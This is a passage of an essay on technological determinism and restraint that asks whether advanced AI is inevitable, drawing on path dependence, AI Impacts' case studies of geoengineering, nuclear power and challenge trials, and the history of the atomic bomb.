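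Langdon Winner, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), objected that constructivists look only at the groups who took part in a dispute, overlooking people whom nobody consulted and rarely asking why some options never came up for discussion. He also complained that they had lost interest in how technologies later affect people and avoided judging whether the results were good.

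Winner's point about missing options matters for the claim about AI. A historian may find disagreement over five designs that all serve the same purpose, such as cutting labour costs. The choice among the designs is real, but the purpose came from somewhere else, and studying the designs alone cannot show whether anyone could have changed it.

### Momentum

In *Technological Momentum*, also in the 1994 collection, Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that people can shape a young technological system fairly easily but have less influence as it matures. A mature system has factories, trained staff, suppliers and investors who depend on it, so society adapts to it more than it adapts to society.

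His study of the German chemical industry shows how this works. The company BASF built high-pressure plants to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives during the First World War. When wartime demand ended, the firm still had expensive equipment and staff trained to use it, so it turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, the chemical group BASF had become part of, signed an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it. Nobody had to take any of these steps, but each was easier than writing off the plants and dismissing the staff.

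Hughes did not think momentum made a system unstoppable. After the 1973 oil embargo, American drivers turned to small imported cars while environmental campaigners pressed for cleaner ones. Even the largest American carmakers changed what they made, but only because several pressures acted at once.

If Hughes is right, a decision to abstain has more effect early in a technology's life than later, so refusing to found the first AI laboratory is a different kind of choice from leaving the tenth. The industry that would build advanced AI may already have momentum of its own, even if it is still undecided whether advanced AI will exist.

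### Path dependence

Momentum concerns one system as it grows, whereas path dependence concerns which of several workable systems wins.

The standard example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes and his colleagues arranged the letters on their typewriter in the 1870s, when the metal arms that carried the letters tended to jam. Typists learned that layout, offices bought machines that typists could use, and schools taught the layout that offices used. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. Almost nobody switched to it, even though, according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

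Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's comparison had been biased towards Dvorak's layout, and that Dvorak, who stood to gain from the layout, had served as a Navy expert on such studies. A government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists to use it. Later studies estimated that it was at most a few per cent faster. QWERTY had also beaten other keyboards in early typing contests.

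The reply is convincing about keyboards. The arrangement of letters that became permanent could have been different, but the choice mattered little. Many inventors had been working on a typewriter, so someone would have invented it anyway.

W. Brian Arthur described the general mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns when each new user makes it more valuable to the next, for instance because makers gain experience or parts become cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engines A and B compete. Half of all buyers value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each sale of an engine adds 1 to its value for every later buyer, and buyers arrive in random order.

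While sales are roughly level, buyers choose the engine they naturally prefer. Once A is four sales ahead, the people who would naturally prefer B value A at 7 + 4 = 11, against 10 for B, so they buy A too. From then on, A's lead can only grow. On average, one engine gets four sales ahead after 16 sales, and each engine is equally likely to be the one that does.

Neither engine in that example is better overall, but Arthur also described a case where the worse technology wins. All buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 for every ten sales, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, the next has even more reason to, and nobody tries B. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 after the same number.

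Liebowitz and Margolis replied to arguments of this kind in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accepted that early events can decide between equally good options, and that people may later regret a choice that was reasonable when they made it. But they doubted that markets often get stuck with something people knew to be worse and could have avoided, because whoever sees the better option can profit from it. In Arthur's example, a firm that owned B could pay the first twenty buyers a total of 63 to choose it, and recover the money from later buyers. This works only if someone owns B, believes in its future and can afford to wait.

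Those conditions were missing in the case Robin Cowan studied in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most nuclear power stations use light water, meaning ordinary water, to slow the neutrons and carry away the heat. Canada developed a heavy-water reactor, while Britain and France worked on reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat. The US Navy chose light water for submarines because it allowed a compact engine. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it built on the navy's work, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold stations at fixed prices, at a loss, to create a market. France gave up its gas-graphite design in 1969.

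Cowan concluded that light-water reactors became dominant because of their early lead and may not have been the best design. Nobody can be sure, because engineers never gained as much experience with the other designs. The reply about profit is weaker here, since governments and regulated utilities made most of the choices. The reactor's design was therefore not fixed in advance, and a submarine programme did much to decide it. Reactors of some kind already existed, and the lock-in was never complete, since Canada kept its own design. How many stations countries built is a separate question, and public opposition also affected it.

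The histories of the bicycle, the machine tool, the keyboard and the reactor thus give evidence about what form a technology takes, but almost none about whether it gets built at all. This is partly because scholars choose cases with recorded arguments over design, and people have those arguments only when they are already building something.

### Replies to Mechanize

The critics' ideas returned in 2025 in responses to the Mechanize essay. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) accepted that technical and economic forces are powerful but denied that they fix the order in which people develop technologies. He argued that, in principle, tools for attacking computer systems need not come before tools for defending them. Deliberately bringing the safer technology forward is called differential technological development.

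His best example is solar power. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete, manufacturers gained experience as sales grew, and costs fell. This is Arthur's engine B with sponsors who paid for the early sales. Another example is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon far sooner than commercial incentives would have. It also shows that such an effort can lapse, since nobody landed there in the fifty years after 1972.

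Drago's third example is AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though, he writes, most people there did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, citing experts' forecasts, which have shortened about tenfold since 2020. But forecasts reflect what experts believe, and they cannot separate the effect of these decisions from that of other events. The weaker conclusion, that choices moved the date, is reasonable, though one actor can often hasten a technology alone, while delaying it requires restraint from everyone able to build it.

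Drago also calls the essay unfalsifiable. If people forgo a powerful technology, a defender can always say that its advantage was not quick or overwhelming enough to count. This criticism is fair if the advantage is judged after the decision, but it would no longer hold if the advantage were judged by what people believed beforehand, which is possible in principle.

The disagreement over form depends on whether AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks it might, because assistive tools are more useful today and have more potential customers, whose varied needs let makers improve the tools quickly. But he thinks that if automation takes too many jobs first, the people who would have bought assistive tools will have less money, and the approach may become too expensive to revive. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, so, like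 the founders of Mechanize, he has a commercial interest in his conclusion.

Path dependence matters most when competing technologies have similar merit. The Mechanize essay denies that assistive tools are comparable to AI that replaces workers, because only the replacement AI can be scaled up without adding workers. If that difference is permanent, an early lead for assistive tools would delay replacement but not prevent it. The two kinds of AI may also share underlying models, in which case money spent on one would make the other cheaper. Drago concedes that both visions are highly speculative and that he cannot guarantee his will work.

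*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by senyakk, takes a position between the two. It responds to a colleague who thought that a few people at a few decisive moments have enough influence to make technological histories diverge. senyakk argues that people develop technologies to meet material needs, so better solutions eventually prevail, and only how long this takes is contingent. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it spread more easily with a small alphabet. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not use submarines in combat for almost two hundred years.

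In senyakk's view, automation is inevitable but its distribution is not. People can still choose where to apply it, how fast, and for whose benefit, though senyakk thinks unequal ownership limits most people's say far more than any law of technical progress does. This accepts that automation will come but contests the other determinist claims, including the one about timing, because people can choose how fast to apply it. Little besides the examples supports the claim that automation is inevitable, and the examples tend to count against determinism about dates, since two centuries passed between a working submarine and its use in war.

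Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, comes closer to the Mechanize view, agreeing that how a society produces things largely predicts its nature. But Keller objects that Barnett and colleagues spend only a paragraph and a half on their claim that a highly automated world will be good, and offer no evidence for it. This is a useful correction, because even proof that advanced AI is inevitable would not be a reason to hurry it.

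### Belief as a cause

In *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt pointed out that scholars had rejected determinism while managers and politicians went on using it. An employer who says that new machines leave no choice but to cut jobs is using determinism to justify the cuts. Wyatt argued that scholars should study such claims because people act on them. Dotson (2015) extended this argument to the technology industry's idea of "permissionless innovation" and looked at how everyday experience leads citizens to see certain technologies as unavoidable.

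Drago thinks belief is especially important in AI because so few people can advance the field. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer by a reported half a billion. Money alone does not reliably produce progress when talent is this scarce. A company therefore benefits from persuading researchers that the outcome is settled, and he calls this doctrine its supporters' most effective recruiting tactic.

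He adds that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit, just as Marx should not have needed a pamphlet to start a revolution that history guaranteed. This argument is weak, because someone can consistently think an outcome is certain and want it sooner. The stronger point is that researchers' belief in inevitability, like that of rival developers, can be self-reinforcing. If enough researchers join because they think the outcome is certain, they help make it likely.

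### Selection by competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to recover what is sound in determinism. He complained that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss one another, and he treated it as a family of claims that differ in degree. Hughes's momentum, for example, allows a good deal of choice at the start, while the nomological version allows none.

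Dafoe argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right because they usually work at different scales. Choices are easy to see in the history of one design over twenty years, but across many societies and several centuries they tend to average out, leaving broad trends. For example, riders argued about the front wheel of the bicycle, but every industrial country had bicycles. Some of this contrast may come from the method, since a historian who covers five centuries has no room for the arguments in a single workshop. Still, the contrast fits the record of isolated societies, which shared kinds of invention but differed in the details.

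Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism to explain why technological change looks more determined at large scales. Some choices about technology bring more wealth or military power. Groups that make those choices expand, or others imitate them, and groups that refuse lose customers, territory or independence. This can happen even if nobody intends the overall result and most people dislike it. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders adopted foreign industry and weapons within a few decades, largely because they feared what would happen if they did not. The same pressure helps explain why several states acquired nuclear weapons.

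Competition is a better foundation for the claim about AI than a fixed sequence of inventions, because it gives people a motive to build the technology, which Heilbroner's constraints do not. But it acts on differences between rivals, so it works quickly only when the advantage is large and arrives soon. It also explains the spread of a technology better than its first appearance, because a rival cannot defeat you with a weapon that nobody has built. Before advanced AI exists, competition can push people to build it only through their expectations of what it would do for whoever gets it first.

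Competitive pressure is strongest on individual firms. A firm that declines a profitable technology can lose its customers and best staff within a few years, and its competitors take over the work. This suggests that one firm's refusal would rarely prevent a technology. The refusal could still make a difference, however, because an early firm can influence which design wins, as General Electric and Westinghouse did.

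A state can stay behind for decades without disappearing, so selection between states is slower than selection between firms. A state can also stop all its own firms at once, which removes the competition among them. The remaining pressure comes from other states, and its strength depends on how many of them could build the technology and how soon. If only one other state is close to building it, the whole argument depends on what that state would do.

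Humanity as a whole has no outside competitor. If every group able to build a technology held back, none would lose ground to a rival, so competition would not select against restraint. Each would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need ways to detect and deter cheating. That is a serious practical difficulty, but not a law of history. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, on LessWrong, Kulveit makes a related objection to an essay by Mechanize. He writes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but that the essay ignores the possibility that it could become one, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its way through the tech tree.

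## Technologies that were possible and wanted but not built

Competition gives firms and states a reason to adopt any technology that benefits them. Yet people have not pursued some feasible and apparently valuable technologies, and these cases are the most direct evidence against the claim that if a technology is useful, someone will build it. They are easy to misjudge, though, because the technology may simply have worked badly, cost too much or offered no particular person or firm a profit.

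AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future effects of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to learn when concerns about ethics or other people's safety can overcome a large concrete incentive. The project looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for vaccines.

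### A test for restraint

A claimed case of restraint should survive seven questions.

1. Was the technology feasible? A proposal on paper may hide a problem that would have ended the project anyway.
2. How large was the gain, judged by what people believed at the time?
3. Who would have captured it? A benefit spread thinly over millions of people gives no single actor much reason to pay.
4. Was there a substitute that worked about as well for a similar price?
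5. How many actors could have gone ahead? One ministry's refusal is weaker evidence than the refusal of thirty governments that could each have acted alone.
6. How long has restraint lasted, counting from when the technology became feasible?
7. Was the cause concern or cost? If it was cost, did concern raise the cost, for example through regulation?

People who decide not to build a technology give up little if the gain would be small, would go to others or is available by other means. Such cases are poor evidence about how people behave under stronger temptation.

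### Geoengineering

The most discussed kind of geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions temporarily cool the Earth this way, so the basic physics is not in much doubt. The side effects are far less certain because nobody has run a full programme.

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that solar geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, or 100 to 10,000 times the direct cost. Indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer crops, could add up to about $100 billion a year, which would cut the ratio to between 10 and 100. The benefit estimate also depends on forecasts of climate damage. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues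 that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, which would make the present gain much smaller.

No single actor could collect the trillions. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on top of its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit, so they could perhaps afford it, but they would risk a backlash in their main markets. Any one actor therefore stood to gain a hundredth to a thousandth of the total.

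Solar geoengineering has no close substitute, since cutting emissions fast enough would cost much more and work more slowly. Many governments could afford it, as more than twenty spend over $10 billion a year on their armed forces. AI Impacts dates the restraint from 1974, when the idea was first proposed. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a later summary of the three cases, AI Impacts finds the lack of deployment unsurprising because most of the benefit would come decades from now. The lack of research is harder to explain by cost.

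Until 2006 scientists treated solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, made the case for studying it, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor tests did not follow. A British project called SPICE planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, but its leaders cancelled the test in 2012 after a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for such work. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have released nothing, but its advisory committee recommended a delay after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

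Heninger attributes this pattern to climate scientists, most of whom oppose geoengineering and advise public funders against it, and to environmental groups, which campaign against each proposed experiment. The argument is partly circular, because governments won't deploy the technology without tests, and opponents resist tests partly because nobody has shown that it is safe.

Private companies have been less willing to wait. Make Sunsets, a small American startup, launches weather balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells customers "cooling credits". Mexico banned the practice in 2023 after a startup released small amounts of the gas there (Hendrik, 2026, *Un startup israeliano-american spune că a creat o particulă*). According to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), the company has 13 months of cash left.

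Stardust Solutions is a more serious attempt. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the Israeli-American company has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and a way to spread them from aircraft. The company hopes to sell the system to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned outdoor experiments as early as April. It also describes a de facto moratorium on large-scale use under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders held a closed meeting on geoengineering in November.

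Geoengineering research is a good example of restraint motivated by concern. But that restraint depended on universities and public funders, which answer to committees, and private funders have begun to bypass it. Governments have not yet been strongly tempted to deploy geoengineering. The world has not decided whether to use the technology, as Kushnir (2026) wrote in December in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*.

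### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors have produced electricity since the 1950s, so they are clearly feasible, and only some countries have held back from using them. Heninger's companion study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares four countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. The United States kept its plants but almost stopped building new ones. Germany closed its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Italy closed all four of its reactors by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster.

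In the United States, it is hard to separate the effect of public concern about nuclear power from the effect of its cost. One set of estimates puts electricity from new American reactors at $129–198 per megawatt-hour, against $44–73 for natural gas and $26–54 for onshore wind. Those prices could deter investors who have no ethical objection to nuclear power. But public concern helped raise the cost of reactors. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and regulators then added stricter rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Fewer orders also meant fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, so limits on deployment slowed improvements in the technology.

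Heninger's estimate of what the United States gave up assumes that reactors under better rules could undercut coal by $20 per megawatt-hour. If a fifth of American electricity switched from coal, the direct saving would be $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. The switch would also avoid around 20,000 early deaths from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage each year. If the reactors replaced gas, however, the direct saving would be close to zero and the deaths avoided would fall to about 2,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that reactors would replace coal, whose share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022, mostly because of gas and wind. Utilities would receive only the direct saving, while the health and climate benefits would go to the public.

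Germany is a clearer case because it closed plants that were already running, after most of the money had been spent. Heninger cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths a year. Less waste and a lower risk of accidents saved $0.2 billion a year. Germans could afford the closures because they could buy other electricity, but the cause was plainly political concern. In Italy, 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors in a 2011 referendum, months after Fukushima.

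Several governments have since moved back toward nuclear power, though Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the Italian government approved a draft law that year to allow new reactors. In the United States, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to license reactors faster.

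AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the current revival of nuclear power almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, say this demand is weakening regulators' standards. Both works oppose the revival, so they may exaggerate AI's share in it. If they are right, the revival fits the idea that a technology is more likely to be built when someone can capture its value. A data-centre owner who needs steady power can keep much of a reactor's value, whereas people who breathe cleaner air cannot be charged for it.

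### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they vaccinate a small group of volunteers and deliberately expose them to the disease. Edward Jenner used this method in 1796 on an eight-year-old boy, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. The restraint is therefore in when researchers use the method and for which diseases.

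During the Covid pandemic, more than 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials. Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that these trials would have taken two months, compared with four for the ordinary trials that began in July 2020. Finishing two months earlier would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives, if economic losses and deaths were spread evenly over the pandemic. Comparing deaths in the years before and after vaccination began gives an estimate of only 20,000 American lives saved. Heninger also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers to people already sick with Covid, which could have saved six months, but he calls this estimate very speculative.

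The two-month figure is also doubtful because it assumes that researchers could have finished all the preparation by July 2020, including growing the virus to medical standards and finding a safe dose. According to the same study, this work normally takes 12–18 months, and at least eight. If researchers had started in January 2020, when scientists first published the virus's genome, an eight-month preparation would have ended in September and the trial in November. Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials that month. The trial might therefore have saved no time, unless someone had prepared for a coronavirus in advance or accepted much greater risks.

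Unlike most of geoengineering's benefits, some of this gain would have gone to the companies. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by releasing its vaccine two months earlier. But researchers need approval from ethics boards, which American law has required since 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Board members have good reason to be cautious however much the public would gain, because a board that approves a harmful study becomes notorious, while few people credit a board that approves a useful one.

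Johnson & Johnson, the US National Institutes of Health and a British partnership all tried to prepare Covid challenge trials in 2020 and 2021. The British trial infected its first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. It studied the infection and did not test a vaccine. Restraint on such trials has since eased. *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* describes a series of trials by a large international collaboration and judges the risks clearly acceptable for those eligible to join.

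Challenge trials are an example of ethical concern overriding a profitable option, but the ordinary trial was a substitute that took about two months longer. The case is evidence that ethical rules can delay something for months in an emergency, but it isn't evidence about whether people can leave a valuable technology unbuilt.

### Four shorter cases

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists cases that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, including genetic engineering of humans, airships and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A similar list in Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes human cloning. Grace founded AI Impacts and wrote the essay to argue that restraint is ordinary.

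**Human cloning** has seemed possible since 1996, when Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep from 277 reconstructed eggs. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible, though many pregnancies would fail and the child might be unhealthy. Many laboratories could try, but nobody has credibly reported a birth in thirty years. Grace points out that countries avoided it without much explicit coordination. They did so largely for ethical reasons, but they also had little incentive to pursue it. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and a government that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the clones to grow up.

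Parents could benefit from **germline editing**, which changes genes that a child will pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from infecting his children by washing his sperm. Couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing their embryos, so the market for editing will be small until people can use it to improve healthy children. In 2025 at least two American startups announced plans to research embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

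**Supersonic airliners** were possible, but airlines mostly didn't want them. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and only the two countries' national airlines flew it. Environmental concerns also played some part. The US Congress ended funding for an American version in 1971, partly because of noise and pollution, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973. But airlines could still fly supersonic aircraft across the Atlantic, and almost all of them chose slower, cheaper ones.

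**CFCs** are also not an example of an unbuilt technology, since manufacturers had used them in refrigerators and sprays for decades. Governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol after scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, and industry moved to other chemicals. Substitutes explain much of the agreement's success, but not all of them were ready beforehand. DuPont, the largest producer, had let its search for replacements lapse in the early 1980s, when it expected little further regulation. The prospect of limits led it to resume the search, which helped produce the substitutes.

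### Maas's list

Maas has assembled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more investigation. His summary of the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), divides them roughly into delays and deliberate abandonments.

Some technologies were delayed for centuries or longer. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. Other technologies were abandoned, including OGAS, an early Soviet plan for a national computer network; French trains that rode on a cushion of air; nuclear-powered aircraft; and a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", which DARPA, the American military research agency, cut in the early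 1990s. Many other abandoned technologies were weapons.

Only some of these are cases of restraint. The flying shuttle went unbuilt for a long time because nobody thought of it, not because anyone decided against it. The sawmill owners held back because they feared the law. Soviet officials appear to have decided to abandon OGAS in a struggle among ministries, not out of concern about its risks.

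Critics object that ordinary technical or economic reasons may explain many of the rest. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that early batteries stored too little energy. Electric cars became competitive again as battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Defenders reply that culture and technology are hard to separate. People may have thought electric cars suited women partly because they had a short range and did not need cranking by hand, and more demand might have paid for better batteries sooner. That could account for some delay, but the fivefold improvement took decades of research on lithium batteries, and the extra demand probably would not have made up the difference.

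Maas largely anticipates this criticism. He accepts that in some cases people judged the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others political instability or institutional infighting decided the matter. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". The 160 cases are therefore possible examples of restraint, and probably far fewer would pass all seven questions.

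### Do substitutes and slow benefits explain the cases?

Barnett and colleagues expect bans to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, so they give less weight to cases where the technology had close substitutes or slow benefits. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation.

| Case | Close substitute? | Quick, large advantage for whoever went ahead? | Do substitutes or slow benefits explain it? |
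|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | No | No, because rivals share the cooling | Partly; the benefit is slow and shared |
| New American reactors | Yes, gas | No | Yes |
| Closing German reactors | Yes, at extra cost | No | Mostly |
| Covid challenge trials | Yes, ordinary trials | Yes, if the trial finished first | Yes; the delay was only months |
| Human cloning | Yes, for most parents | No | Yes |
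| Germline editing | Yes, for most couples | Not yet | Mostly |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes, slower aircraft | No | Yes |
| CFCs | Only partly at first | No | Partly; limits encouraged substitutes |

None of the eight technologies went unbuilt despite promising its adopter an overwhelming and immediate advantage and having no substitute, so the cases don't refute the narrow version of Barnett and colleagues' rule. They do count against the broader claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever people choose, because German, Italian and French choices about reactors had large and lasting effects.

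Geoengineering fits the reply least well, because its alternatives are much more expensive and its expected benefit to the world is huge. Barnett and colleagues can still exclude it because a country that cools the planet gains little advantage over its rivals. That distinction is reasonable, but it changes the explanation for why a technology isn't built from a lack of usefulness to a lack of competitive advantage, and a technology can be extremely useful without giving one country an edge over another.

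If thirty years is too short for the cloning case to show that people can permanently refuse a technology, it is also too short to show that they can't. But in a debate about when a technology will arrive, thirty years would be a very long delay.

A fair test of the rule would need technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages, and few civilian technologies do. Barnett and colleagues prefer to test it on nuclear weapons, which several states built and many others did not.

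### What the lists leave out, and what they let in

Lists of technological restraint probably miss many cases. Maas notes that they include only what someone publicly documented, and that people remember a frightening new weapon better than a proposal nobody pursued. After a government drops a project because it seems dangerous, later readers may also assume that it would never have worked. Restraint that stops research early can hide a case too, because people never learn whether the technology was feasible. If climate scientists had kept their taboo on geoengineering, today's estimates of its value might not exist, and nobody would list it as a temptation.

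*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why developers abandon AI systems, using a public database of incidents and a survey of practitioners. It finds that developers do so because of ethical worries and for a wide range of other reasons. It also notes that research on abandonment has concentrated on systems that developers withdrew after release, because the public never saw the ones they dropped early.

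Other biases make the lists too long. AI Impacts finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, which favours striking stories, much as Ogburn and Thomas's sources favoured famous disputes over priority. Advocates' estimates for an unbuilt technology also go untested. Engineers learned what Concorde cost to run by running it, but no programme has tested the figure of $1–10 billion a year for geoengineering. Some of the listed technologies would probably have been bad investments.

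The lists can also make restraint look more durable than it is, because a technology drops off them once someone builds it. Grace mentions that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. During the ban this would have looked like firm restraint, but it now looks like a delay of about thirty years, and some of today's cases may end the same way.

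Like the lists of multiples, these lists have no total to compare with. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", which is true if the total includes every pointless machine that anyone could make. Her penicillin example is a better measure of the strength of economic pressure. After Fleming's observation in 1928, nobody made a serious attempt to develop a drug until 1939, even though nobody was restraining the work and bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. An absent technology is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because long delays are common even without it.

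A researcher could avoid both biases by starting with technologies that experts called feasible and valuable at some past date, then finding out what happened to each. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel assembled by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The misses include technologies that proved too hard or too expensive as well as any that people refused, so the researcher would still have to ask the seven questions about each.

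## The atomic bomb and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology. Historians also know the bomb's development in enough detail to ask who else would have built it, and when.

### One idea, five programmes

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Laboratories had been causing fission unknowingly since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes fission as an idea that was obvious in retrospect but that the world's physicists and chemists missed for four years.

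The next idea, a chain reaction that could power a bomb, came much faster. In a chain reaction, each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Before the discovery of fission, only Leo Szilard (in 1933) and Lev Landau (in 1934) had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week.

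Szilard wanted to keep the chain-reaction research secret. He and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi in New York, and Fermi agreed not to publish. But Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April 1939, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. So the replaceability claim holds almost perfectly for the idea, and one group's restraint achieved little once another group declined to join it.

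By 1941 Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all had some kind of nuclear programme. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment". The programmes were not fully independent, though, and the help that some of them received made a large difference. Four of them made a basic mistake about how to build a bomb or a reactor. (A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons down.)

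| Programme | Mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Planned a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled | British scientists explained the problem in 1941 |
| Britain | Measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a moderator | American scientists corrected the error |
| Germany | Made the same error with graphite | Never found out, and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged |
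| Soviet Union | Considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which needs enriched uranium | Learned from spies in 1943 that natural uranium would work |

None of these steps was very hard, but a team that made a mistake rarely went back to check, and three of the four needed someone else to correct them. Counting five programmes as five potential replacements therefore overstates how many would have succeeded alone.

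Britain was ahead on theory. In July 1941 its MAUD committee, a group of scientists advising the government, reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who pressed the case in Washington. The American government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before making it a top priority in September 1942, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. The American effort, known as the Manhattan Project, peaked in 1944, when it took about 0.4% of the country's GDP and employed some 125,000 people.

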